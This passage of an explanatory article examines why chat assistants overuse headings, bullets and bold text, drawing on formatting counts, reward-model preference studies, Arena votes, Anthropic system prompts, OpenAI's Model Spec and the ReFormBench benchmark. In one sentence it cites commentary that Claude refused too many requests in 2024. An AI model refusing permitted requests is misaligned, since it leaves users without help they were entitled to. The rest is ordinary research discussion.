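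Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic formatted much less than their older ones. This partly supports the idea that complaints have moved from bullets to prose because newer models use fewer bullets. But GPT-5.4's score of zero may not apply to ChatGPT, because Freeburg used the model directly, as developers do, and OpenAI says GPT-5 leaves out Markdown by default in that setting. Age also doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, scored zero too.

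With the prose-only instruction, eleven of the twelve models used no formatting, although two of them had used none without it. The rate for the twelfth, Claude Haiku 3.5, fell by 83%. This is a strong result for an instruction of one or two sentences, but essays are an easy case because people expect them to be in paragraphs. Each model also had to follow the instruction only once, not throughout a long conversation.

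The samples are small. Ten essays come to about 10,000 words per model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three, so its rate rests on about three elements in total. Freeburg warns that individual essays varied a lot and that different prompts might give different rates. (Freeburg's main thesis is about punctuation: that the em dash is a trace of Markdown habits which survives when a model writes plain prose.)

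### Base models

If a base model already formats its text heavily, the habit must come at least partly from its training documents. Sun and colleagues seem to disagree with Freeburg about whether base models do this.

Sun and colleagues thought that base models probably write mostly plain text, because layout alone identified which model wrote a response only 38.5% of the time. They inferred this, as the published curves don't include base models. Four base models would have been just as hard to tell apart if they all used plenty of bullets in the same way.

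The task also made plain text likely for the base models, which continued passages from web pages while the assistants answered questions. Sun and colleagues used a setting that discourages repetition in the base models, which may have reduced bulleted lists because they repeat the same symbol on every line.

Freeburg compared the base and assistant versions of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ten essay topics. The base version used more formatting. The assistant version also appears among the twelve models, however, and its two rates don't match:

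| Llama 3.1 8B | Words | Elements | Elements per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 8,186 | 28 | 3.4 |
| Assistant version, in the same comparison | 9,241 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant version, among the twelve models | About 10,000 | About 19 | 1.9 |

The base version formatted more than six times as much as the assistant using the lower rate, but less than twice as much using the higher one. Freeburg ran a compressed copy of each version on a local computer for the direct comparison, which may explain some of the gap. Chance could explain the rest, because one essay with a fourteen-item list would account for half of the base version's elements.

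Some of the 28 elements could also belong to a continuation of the prompt rather than to an essay. A base model only continues text, and a web page that assigns an essay may well go on with a heading, a list of requirements or more essay topics.

Later work confirms that base models are sensitive to a prompt's layout. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave base models three sample answers before each question, either with their lists and bold text or with the same content without them. They then discarded replies that were irrelevant, unfinished or full of junk. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they discarded 17.7% of the replies after plain samples and 9.0% after formatted ones. For another base model, OLMo 3, the figures were 23.9% and 9.0%.

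Those percentages measure whether replies were usable, not how much formatting they had, but they show that a few asterisks in the prompt can change what a base model writes next. Sun and colleagues and Freeburg could therefore both be right about their own tasks. A base model continues in the format it is given, writing plain paragraphs after a web article and a worksheet after a prompt that looks like one. Neither result shows whether post-training adds formatting in general, because nobody has counted the formatting in base and assistant versions of several models answering the same questions under the same conditions.

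### Counts from real conversations

Essays turn out to be a poor guide to chat. Xue and colleagues counted formatting in 747 conversations from November 2024, nearly all with GPT-4o. The participants were US adults who had to look up a subject such as immigration or road repairs so that they could discuss it with their neighbours. On average, each of ChatGPT's replies contained:

| Element | Average per reply |
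|---|---|
| Headings | 2.55 |
| Bullets | 6.78 |
| Numbered points | 1.92 |
| Bold phrases | 10.63 |
| All four | 21.89 |

GPT-4o used 5.38 elements per 1,000 words in Freeburg's essays. Its rate in these conversations was about four times as high if every reply was 1,000 words long, and higher if the replies were shorter. Some of the difference may come from ChatGPT's system prompt, which was not used for Freeburg's essays. Most of it probably comes from the task, since people preparing for a discussion wanted pros, cons and possible solutions, which are easy to list.

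Formatting also varied widely, from none in at least one conversation to an average of 104 elements per reply in another. The participants were real people, but the researchers chose their topics and asked for at least five exchanges, so the figures come from assigned research rather than everyday chat.

Compar:IA is a website run by the French government where visitors ask their own questions, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) counted headings, list items, bold text, code blocks and emojis in the answers behind about 137,000 votes on 116 models. Such votes may help cause heavy formatting, but the data are useful here because they show which models format most.

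Zilinskas and colleagues recalculated the website's ranking to allow for formatting, but they don't give an average count for each model. A model's change in rating had a correlation of −0.98 with its average amount of formatting, so the models that lost most were the heaviest formatters. Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 37th to 56th. GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th, which suggests that it formats lightly. The Mistral model dates from December 2025, so some recent models still format heavily.

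Larger collections of ordinary conversations exist too, such as the 84,000 about money and health that Wang, Bilal and Zaman analysed. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, ShareChat and WildChat, and recorded eleven features of each reply. These included web links, disclaimers and expressions of doubt, but not headings or lists, which a fairly simple program could count.

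### Headings depend on the model, lists on the question

Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 assistants released between 2024 and 2026. They gave each one 279 open-ended prompts based on real conversations, after removing any requests for a particular format. They kept at least 30 replies from each model to each prompt, or more than 150,000 in total. They then took pairs of replies and checked how often only one of the two had headings, and did the same for lists.

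| Pair of replies | Only one has a heading | Only one has a list |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same question | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Different models, same question | 40.4% | 16.1% |
| Any two replies, picked at random | 50.7% | 36.8% |

Two replies from the same model to the same question will usually either both have headings or both lack them. Replies from different models differ far more often, and changing the question as well adds only a little. Lists vary less between models, which mostly use them for the same questions. Someone who dislikes headings might therefore avoid them by switching assistants, but this probably wouldn't work for lists.

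The bottom row also gives a rough idea of how common headings and lists were, even though Qiu and colleagues report differences between replies and not totals. If a share *p* of all replies has a heading, the chance that exactly one of two random replies has a heading is:

    2p(1 − p)

The share of pairs in which only one reply has headings can't be higher than 50%, which it reaches when half of all replies have them. The reported 50.7% is slightly above this maximum, presumably because the researchers sampled a limited number of pairs, so about half of the replies must have had at least one heading. For lists, the reported 36.8% fits either 24% or 76% of replies having one. The higher share is much more likely, because with the lower one at least half of the replies with headings would have had no list.

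Headings in half of all replies and lists in three-quarters would be a lot for these prompts. A document-style reply suits some of them, such as a request for academic research ideas, but others are casual, such as "Show me a joke?" and "What is the best feeling in the world?"

Models have become more alike in their use of lists. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models and found that disagreement between models about whether to use a list fell by 39.8% from 2024 to 2026. Disagreement about headings rose by 8%, but this could be due to chance. The fall in disagreement about lists doesn't show whether the models came to use more lists or fewer.

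Most of the 18 models are small, because the researchers needed dozens of replies to every prompt and larger models would have cost too much. Those larger models may behave differently. Searches found no published heading or list counts for the leading models released in the second half of 2026.

### Casual and emotional exchanges

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Freeburg measured formatting in the conversations where it seems most out of place, such as casual chat or messages from someone who has just lost a parent. Their studies used 1,000-word essays and machine-written prompts. The prompts used by Qiu and colleagues include some casual ones, but the overall figures mix them with requests for LinkedIn posts and coding advice. The best evidence on emotional messages is still the close reading by Saha, Jain and colleagues.

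Biswas and Lin have already sorted their conversations by whether the opening message asks for information, asks for a task or expresses something, and self-expression is one of their topics. To get the missing count, a researcher could take the expressive messages and the very short questions from the same collections and report the share of replies with any heading or list. Unlike rates per 1,000 words, this share would not be distorted by short replies. Several people could then read a sample of the formatted replies and judge whether the content or the occasion called for the structure.

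The main drawback would be the age of the data. The WildChat exchanges stop in July 2025 and the ShareChat ones in October 2025, so the results would describe GPT-4o far better than the assistants people use now.

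## Why the habit carries over from documents to conversation

People who write reports full of headings usually stop when they text a friend, but chat assistants often carry on. The main explanation blames the way companies collect and use people's ratings. It has four steps:

1. Raters compare two single replies side by side.
2. On average, the reply with more structure wins somewhat more often.
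3. Post-training rewards whatever wins on average.
4. The model therefore learns to use structure with too little regard for the occasion.

If all four are true, an assistant could put a heading on a joke even though nobody likes jokes with headings.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of replies, each pair made up of one list and one paragraph. Eighty pairs respond to tasks, such as comparing phones, and twenty respond to casual chat.

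| Kind of question | Pairs | Wins for the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Chat | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 62 | 62% |

In chat, the paragraph won 14 times out of 20. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that people like lists.

Companies can't ask people to rate every reply a model writes during training, so they often train a reward model, a program that learns from preference data to score replies. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

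    P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives every list the same bonus, a bonus of 0.49 reproduces the overall 62%. With a separate bonus for each kind of question, lists would get +0.85 in tasks and −0.85 in chat, so the single bonus is too small for tasks and has the wrong sign for chat.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. It rewards the assistant for replies that score well and penalizes it for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In theory, ideal training would multiply the assistant's odds of using a list by e^(bonus ÷ penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, which *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used for some of its training, a bonus of 0.49 multiplies the odds by about 134. An assistant that started with lists in half of its replies would then use them in 99%, in chat as well as in tasks. Real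 training may stop well short of this, but it could turn a 62% majority into almost a rule.

This argument has a gap. A reward model receives the question as well as the reply, so it could learn to score lists differently in chat, and the data includes the 14 chat pairs in which the list lost. The explanation holds only if the reward model fails to learn from those pairs, perhaps because there are so few or because "lists are good" is a simpler pattern.

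### Do structured replies win?

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a site LMSYS ran where people choose between replies from two unnamed models, as on Compar:IA. It estimated how length and Markdown affected the votes after allowing for the strength of each model. The table converts the results into the chance that a reply with one standard deviation more of one feature beats an equally good reply. This assumes that LMSYS scaled its measures in the usual way.

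| Feature | Chance of winning, allowing for length | Chance of winning, ignoring length |
|---|---|---|
| More list items | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| More headings | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| More bold text | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Greater length | 56.2% | Not applicable |

Most of the apparent advantage of lists came from length, since longer replies tend to contain more of them. Even so, when LMSYS controlled for both length and Markdown, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary from the same year, describes GPT-4o mini's "distinctive list-and-line-breaks-style" but also notes that its rival Claude refused too many requests, so layout wasn't the only reason for GPT-4o mini's wins.

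LMSYS warned that its analysis was observational, and Arena, as the site is now called, repeated the warning when it added emotional tone to the method in 2025. The results also combine all kinds of question into one average, which could hide a loss in chat.

Zhang and colleagues took replies containing a list or bold text, removed only that formatting, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the two versions. Counting ties as half a win, it preferred the version with the list 75.75% of the time and the version with bold text 89.5% of the time. For human preferences, the researchers had only ordinary Arena votes, in which winning replies contained more lists and bold text than losing ones. The human preference was generally weaker than GPT-4's.

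In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to an almost casual question about what the last word will be at the end of the world and who will say it. It ranked one answer below the other, then reversed the ranking when the lower-ranked answer was given bold text and a list.

For a controlled test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, producing a more structured and a less structured version of each. Three people judged each pair. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the paper describes people's preference for structure as equal to that of the models.

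Reward models seem to have learned to favor lists because people really did prefer them. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that models and people disagreed about structure in only 12.6% or about 15% of cases (the paper gives both figures), the lowest rate of the five features they studied. This is easy to miss because the abstract stresses the average rate of about 40% across all five, which include jargon and vagueness. When the researchers trained reward models to favor structure less, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though the increase could be due to chance.

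The human preference is probably weaker in ordinary use. The instructions asked raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", and the paper's sample question is about the health benefits of exercise, which are parallel items that suit a list. In a sample of the reward models' own training data, people chose the structured reply in 65.5% of the pairs where only one reply was structured. (The paper also prints the wrong instruction for making the plain versions. It tells GPT-4o to remove flattery, not structure. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers used it, some of the plain versions may have kept their lists.)

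In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) checked 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024 for 40 traits. Structured formatting was the trait most closely linked to winning votes, just ahead of length. In a separate collection of ratings, experts favoured structure slightly less than other people did, and GPT-4 Turbo's ratings showed the strongest preference for it. Companies that replace human raters with AI may therefore reward lists more.

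In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Among the remaining Arena votes, Markdown was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length. This is far more than LMSYS found, partly because the two analyses measure formatting differently. Movva and colleagues also didn't control for which model wrote each reply, so strong models that happen to format heavily could account for some of the gap.

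This result doesn't fit well with the example of the 100 pairs. If people strongly preferred chat replies without lists, removing the maths and code should have weakened the preference for Markdown, yet it remained strong. The remaining questions may include many requests for plans and recommendations, where a list is useful.

Some people choose the plainer reply. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Arena votes in which the losing reply was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much Markdown. Sorting all the votes by whether the person was chatting or wanted a task done would show whether these losses are more common in chat.

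### From ratings to habits

Zhang and colleagues also give the most direct evidence that training passes on a preference for lists. They started with about 71,600 pairs of replies, from which they had removed replies containing lists or bold text. A reward model trained on these pairs was nearly neutral about lists, choosing them 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the preferred reply contained a list raised the figure to 71.5%, and adding about 500 raised it to 77.5%.

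These few pairs probably had such a large effect because nothing else in the data contradicted them. Real preference data would include some pairs in which the list loses, like the chat row in the example.

Next, the researchers used several reward models to train the assistant version of Llama 3 8B. It already used lists and bold text often, and it used more of both after training with each reward model, including the nearly neutral one. In another experiment, with a model that used less formatting, the increase was larger when the model kept writing new replies for scoring than when it learned from a fixed set. Writing new replies lets a model discover which formats score well, and adding a list is much easier than improving an answer.

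Developers can correct the reward model. One of Zhang and colleagues' reward models preferred lists 92.5% of the time and bold text 89.0% of the time. After they separated its score for format from its score for quality, both preferences fell to nearly 50%. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports similar success with another method. Its figures before correction are identical to Zhang and colleagues', so they probably come from the same measurement and don't add independent evidence of the problem.

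Deleting every formatted pair works less well. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, they lost 57% of their data, and the reward model became worse at judging replies.

A reward model that is neutral about formatting is useful for judging whether an answer is correct. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a test in which some of the hardest pairs match a good plain-text answer with a worse one in Markdown, and a model that treats layout as quality fails those pairs. But a neutral model doesn't teach an assistant when to format, because it gives no bonus for putting funeral tasks in a list and no penalty for using a list in a message of condolence.

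Released models offer weaker evidence, because outsiders can't see how companies trained them. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues found that it used much more bold and italic text than the version Meta released. The experimental version scored 0.96 on their scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no consistent difference. This result would be expected if Meta had adapted the model to win votes, but it doesn't prove that Meta did.

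A company's models can change quickly. On the same scale, GPT-5 Chat used more bold and italic text than GPT-4o (0.69), whereas its successor, GPT-5.1 Chat, used less than GPT-4o (−0.50). If ratings do push models towards formatting, OpenAI evidently found a way to counteract that.

### Other explanations

Markdown is common in the text that models learn from before post-training. Freeburg points out that widely used training collections include GitHub and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and argues that selecting for well-organised text also selects for Markdown. Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their training text is Markdown.

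Freeburg sees this as complementary to the explanation from ratings. The model learns headings and bullets from the training text, and post-training then makes them more or less common. This is plausible, since base models can already produce lists when given a suitable prompt. But the training text also contains a lot of plain conversation, so the Markdown in it doesn't alone explain why an assistant would format its reply to a casual message like a manual. It also doesn't easily explain the reversal between GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat, unless OpenAI changed the training text a lot in between.

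Another explanation is that raters read replies instead of listening to them. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), for example, studies raters' eye movements as they read two written answers. Raters who only read can't notice that bullets run together when a speech engine reads them aloud. People who listened to replies also gave them lower marks for length than people who read the same replies. This helps to explain lists in voice assistants, but it can't explain lists in typed chat.

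Rating replies one at a time may help carry the habit into conversation. A rater usually judges a reply before seeing how it affects the rest of the conversation, which could put questions at a disadvantage because their benefit comes in the next turn. In the Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed, replies that ended with a follow-up question were slightly more likely to lose. Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, another collection of human ratings, replies that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 percentage points more often. These effects are small, but they suggest that single-reply ratings undervalue things that help a conversation along, which may include plain paragraphs.

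A model may also imitate its own earlier replies. It reads the conversation so far before writing each new reply, so after answering a question about mortgages with a table, it might put a heading on its reply to "Thanks, I'm off to bed." None of these studies tests this, although the effect of sample answers on base models makes it plausible. Researchers could test it by comparing how a model answers the same casual message after a formatted reply and after a plain one. Imitation could explain why formatting persists in a conversation, but it wouldn't explain why the first reply was formatted.

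### Perhaps people simply like structure

If people choose the structured reply almost nine times out of ten, companies may just be giving them what they want, and the complaints may come from a minority. This objection is serious, and the evidence from Bharadwaj and colleagues strengthens it.

But choosing between two replies differs from having a conversation. Raters have to choose quickly, and headings and bullets make the texts easier to scan. The raters in that experiment judged no more than three pairs each, on questions that someone else had asked, and had no use for the answers. A reply that looks thorough can win in those conditions even if its style becomes tiresome with repeated use. Someone who talks to an assistant every day also needs to follow its reasoning and may want it to sound less like a printed document.

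This explanation is incomplete, because Arena voters ask their own questions and still tend to prefer Markdown. Regular users might even come to like headings more if they learn to skip to the part they need. A company could test this by giving some users a lightly formatted assistant for a month and others the usual one, then letting everyone try both and choose which to keep.

### The step without direct evidence

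Raters tend to prefer structured answers, and training can turn that preference into a habit. But these studies don't show that votes on task questions make a model format its casual replies. Zhang and colleagues counted lists and bold text in answers to general test questions, without separating the casual ones. Formatting also depends partly on the question, since Qiu and colleagues found that different assistants mostly use lists for the same questions.

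The example's claim that raters prefer replies without lists in chat is also untested. If they prefer lists there too, ratings could explain the habit without any misleading average. The problem would then be that raters judge one reply at a time, and collecting more votes on casual questions wouldn't help.

To test the missing step, researchers could train one copy of a model on votes about tasks and another on the same votes plus some from casual chat, then count the lists in both copies' replies to casual messages. If the first copy used more lists than it did before training, the habit would have carried over from tasks to chat. The second copy would show whether votes from chat can prevent this. A few chat votes might be enough, since about 100 pairs gave Zhang and colleagues' reward model a clear preference for lists.

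## Instructions to format less and how well they work

A company that dislikes its model's formatting can retrain the model or write an instruction. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the formatting they ask for. Anthropic gives Claude a system prompt at the start of every conversation in its apps, so a new instruction can take effect the same day. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and serves as a target in training. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match the spec.

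### Anthropic's system prompts

Anthropic began publishing these prompts in August 2024. According to Willison (2026), the company keeps old versions online beside the current ones but doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

Anthropic's early prompts for Claude dealt with layout mainly by asking for Markdown around code. By the release of Claude 4 in May 2025, Anthropic was also telling Claude not to use lists in casual conversation, or when someone wanted empathy or advice. The same prompt also ruled out lists in reports, documents and explanations unless the person asked for one.

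In April 2026, Anthropic still banned lists in reports and explanations in its prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. It also asked for sentences and paragraphs in typical conversations and in answers to simple questions. A later sentence in the same passage allows lists when an answer has many sides and can't be clear without them. This exception conflicts with the ban when a user asks for a comparison of mortgages, which is an explanation with many sides.

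The same prompt bans bullets when Claude declines a task, on the grounds that extra care can make a refusal easier to accept. This seems sensible for most refusals, since three bulleted reasons for a "no" could easily read like a form letter.

Breunig compares the list rules for Fable 5, a later Claude model, with the rewritten rules for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 rules are mostly a shorter version of the Opus 4.7 rules.

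| Situation | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Content with many sides | Lists only if essential for clarity | Lists if they help with clarity |
| Reports and explanations | Prose, unless the person asks for a list | No separate rule |
| Length of each bullet | At least one or two sentences | No rule |
| Friendly, personal or emotional chat | Prose, as in any typical conversation | No formatting, with a reason |
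| Declining a request | No bullets | No bullets |

Fable 5.1's rules are looser for information and stricter for personal conversation. The rule for personal conversation resembles Claude 4's, but this time Anthropic explained that formatting can make a friendly or emotional chat feel too formal.

The old prompt's wording partly supports Breunig's view that an unexplained rule against bullets made Fable 5's prose worse. Anthropic told Fable 5 to put lists inside sentences, as in "some things include: x, y, and z". A model can satisfy that instruction by deleting the bullets and joining the same fragments with commas. The job offer would then become "some things to consider include higher pay, higher train fares and a ninety-minute journey", which is as unhelpful as the original list. But Breunig compared the prompts and didn't test the replies, so his comparison doesn't show how much the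 new explanation improved the writing.

Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes writing style and formatting in the list of topics at the top. The equivalent list in *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has neither, though it does include the topic of instructions written for earlier models. Anthropic may have decided that the newer model needs less advice about layout. The developer guide doesn't show which rules about list formatting Anthropic kept in its own chat prompt for Fable 5.2.

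### OpenAI's Model Spec

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, described a setting called "interactive", which was on by default. The model would then use Markdown and a chatty style with clarifying questions, but would give only a bare answer if the setting was turned off. The more conversational setting was therefore also the more formatted one, which made some technical sense because not every program can render Markdown.

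OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* describes the February 2025 version's section on style, which aims for clarity and usability, "whether it's neat bullet points, concise code snippets, or a voice conversation". By October 2025, the spec no longer included the "interactive" setting. The only setting still listed was a limit on reply length, and the default of using Markdown had become a separate guideline near the end of the document.

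That default is weaker than it sounds, because a plain sentence is valid Markdown and a model can follow the guideline without producing any bullets. Under another guideline in the October 2025 text, formatting should be "used judiciously" to help the user scan the reply. A firmer default, which only an explicit instruction can override, is to give short, conversational answers to people who are chatting or have a simple factual question. OpenAI also asks for a direct answer to a question rather than a list of facts. In its example, about the capital of France, the good reply is one sentence.

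Some of the most useful guidance on layout is in examples that don't mention layout. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user whose father died last year feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. The approved reply suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal, a photo album and planting a tree. It puts these suggestions in an ordinary paragraph, between a few sentences of sympathy and an offer to listen, where many assistants would use five bullets with bold labels.

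The October 2025 text also ranks instructions. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users. Guidelines, including those on Markdown and formatting, come last, and the context can override them without an explicit instruction. In principle, a user who chats casually is therefore implicitly asking for a casual layout. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one wins, so a user who writes "no bullets, please" and then asks for a bulleted shopping list should get the list.

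OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to a Spanish-language news report, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed the style guidance because the right style varies with a user's language, culture and personal tastes, and the user's feedback and context show what those tastes are.

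The change is smaller than a move from rules to judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi considers the new version similar to the old one and still made of rules of action. He also objects that OpenAI used the label "style guidance" when it removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he regards as much more than style.

OpenAI's guides to particular models still advise developers on formatting. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* quotes the guide to an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says tends to use "lists, tables and Markdown to make responses scannable". For apps that need plainer text, the guide includes a sample prompt that calls for clear, concise paragraphs, with lists only for parallel or sequential information. Those two criteria for lists are close to the first two questions of the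 content test.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, is briefer by default, so OpenAI suggests that developers reconsider instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to it. An instruction that corrected the old model could make the new one too brief. Similarly, "avoid bullets" could overcorrect a new model that already uses fewer of them.

### ReFormBench

A model may not follow a published formatting rule. ReFormBench, by Gao and colleagues, is the most detailed test so far of whether instructions change a model's default formatting.

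The researchers began with 910 questions in English and Chinese, taking 553 from public collections and writing the other 357. They used GPT-5.4 to remove any mention of format from the questions, then had ten models answer them. They sorted the formatting in the answers into 66 features, which include visible ones, such as bullet lists, headings and tables, and ones that concern content, such as ending with an offer of more help.

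An instruction can require or forbid each feature. GPT-5.4 combined three of these requirements at a time and worked them into the questions. Gao and colleagues discarded the instructions that were easiest for the ten models and kept 5,000. They also had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, write and check a sample answer to each one to make sure the instructions were possible to follow.

One question gives dates from a ship's log and asks when the cargo was inspected (20 May). The instruction requires exactly three lines with no blanks between them, bullets on the first two, and the inspection date only on the third. Gemini 3.5 Flash met all of these requirements. Without the instruction, such a reply would clearly be over-formatted for a question that needs one date.

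#### A small case

The scoring is strict. Suppose someone asks how to keep tomatoes fresh and, without any formatting instructions, the model gives a bullet list with no headings and ends by offering more help. An instruction to drop the bullets, add headings or leave out the offer would go against that default, and Gao and colleagues call each of these a target.

The researchers then put the question in three versions. Each has three requirements, but some of those in versions 2 and 3 match what the model already does, and it meets them all. The targets turn out like this:

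| Version | No bullets | Add headings | No closing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Not included |
| 3 | Pass | Not included | Not included |

This example comes from Gao and colleagues, except for the tomatoes. The simpler of their two scores is the share of versions in which the model met all three requirements. The model did so in versions 1 and 3, so it scores 67%.

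For the stricter score, a target counts as a success only if the model meets it in every version that includes it. Dropping the bullets succeeds, but adding headings fails because the model misses that target in version 2. The closing offer appears in only one version, so it isn't scored alone. The model therefore meets one of two targets, for a score of 50%.

Pairs come next. "No bullets" with "no closing offer" succeeds, but both pairs that include headings fail, which gives 33%. The set of all three fails too, for 0%. The final score is the average of the three levels:

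    (1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 27.8%

One mistake in six attempts at a target lowered the model's strict score from a possible 100% to 28%. A model can therefore score low on ReFormBench even if it follows most instructions.

#### Results

| Model | All three requirements met | One target | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 80% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 79% | 62% | 46% |
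| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 78% | 60% | 43% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 78% | 77% | 60% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 76% | 74% | 55% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66% | 66% | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65% | 67% | 46% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 64% | 41% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 56% | 55% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52% | 62% | 38% | 21% |

Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, did best at every level. Even so, it succeeded with only half of the sets of three targets.

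Its 80% for one target is better than it looks, because each target appeared in about four versions on average. A model that succeeded 95% of the time, independently in each version, would succeed in all four about 81% of the time. By the same rough calculation, Claude Opus 4.6's 64% corresponds to a success rate of about 89% per reply.

The scores are partly estimated. Two AI models judged every reply against each requirement, and they disagreed on about 12% of 150,000 judgements. Gao and colleagues reviewed roughly a third of those disagreements by hand and estimated the rest. They didn't review cases where the two judges agreed, so any mistake that both made is still in the results.

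### Why a single request for prose does better

These results seem to conflict with Freeburg's experiment, in which eleven of twelve models used no headings, bullets, bold or numbered lists when asked for prose only. Claude Opus 4.6, which was in both studies, complied in all of Freeburg's essays but met all three requirements for only 60% of ReFormBench's instructions.

Much of the gap comes from asking for three things at once. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.6-27B by giving it the three requirements of each instruction separately, in three replies. Averaged over all the requirements, it met about 89% of them. If someone needs three successes in a row at that rate, simple multiplication gives:

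    0.89 × 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.70

The researchers' own estimate was also 70%. When the model had to meet all three requirements in one reply, it succeeded 64% of the time. So most of the drop from 89% to 64% comes from having three chances to fail instead of one, and only the last six percentage points come from the difficulty of combining the requirements.

The same test roughly indicates how hard formatting habits are to override. Given one requirement at a time, Qwen3.6-27B met 86.8% of those that went against its unprompted format and 91.3% of those that agreed with it. The 4.5-point gap is fairly small, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty, since a demand for exactly three headings with set names is harder to satisfy than a ban on headings.

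ReFormBench has 666 requirements to include section headings and only 82 to omit them. For document titles, the figures are 861 and 55. A model can therefore lose marks by adding too little structure or the wrong structure. Gao and colleagues describe a reply that had the right headings and numbered steps but failed because one step contained two actions, checking a list and then submitting an order, when each step was supposed to contain only one.

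Freeburg's request only asked the model to leave out headings, bullets, bold and numbered lists. This is one simple change, because a model that writes plain paragraphs leaves out all four without having to count or add anything. Gao and colleagues discarded the easiest instructions, so requests this simple were probably among the first they removed.

The two results are therefore compatible. A person who wants the next answer in plain paragraphs can usually get it by asking, while a company that needs a precise layout every time should expect failures. A more careful prompt helps somewhat. With each instruction, Gao and colleagues also told Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model at meeting all three requirements, to identify every requirement, plan the smallest structure that would satisfy them, leave out anything unrequested, and check its answer. The share of instructions it followed completely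 rose from 53% to 65%, but its success with sets of three requirements rose only from 21% to 28%.

Neither study covers what happens later in a conversation. Some users on OpenAI's forum saw bullets or bold text come back after a correction. Anthropic appears to take this problem seriously, since the April 2026 prompt mentions a reminder that the company can attach to a user's message to help Claude remember its instructions in a long conversation. Researchers could usefully test this by asking for plain prose once, continuing for fifty turns on subjects that invite lists, and recording when the first bullet returns.

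### Fixed rules and judgement

A rule may be bad even if models can follow it. In October 2025, OpenAI defended having detailed defaults. It granted that a model could in theory work out some matters of style from general principles, but thought that doing so in every conversation would be impractical and would probably make the model less predictable. Rules are also easier to check, because a program can count the bullets in a million replies, while judging whether each list helped its reader takes a person or another model.

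Relying on a model's judgement has a further problem, because people already complain about its poor judgement of layout. If training on ratings has made a model tend to put a heading on a joke, deleting the rule against headings won't correct that.

On the other side, the people who write rules can't foresee every reader. Suppose someone types out the labels on five boxes of tablets and adds: "Dad came home from hospital today. Can you explain when he takes what?" This person has asked for an explanation and hasn't mentioned a list. Under a blanket ban, the reply might be:

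> He takes the blood pressure tablet at breakfast, the water tablet at breakfast and lunch, the antibiotic at breakfast, lunch and bedtime, the cholesterol tablet at bedtime, and the painkiller at breakfast and bedtime.

Everything in this sentence is correct, but it's a poor thing to have in your hand at lunchtime. To find out what is due, the reader has to go through all five medicines and notice "lunch" twice. Missing one of them means that the father misses a dose. A list avoids this:

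> * **Breakfast:** blood pressure tablet, water tablet, antibiotic, painkiller
> * **Lunch:** water tablet, antibiotic
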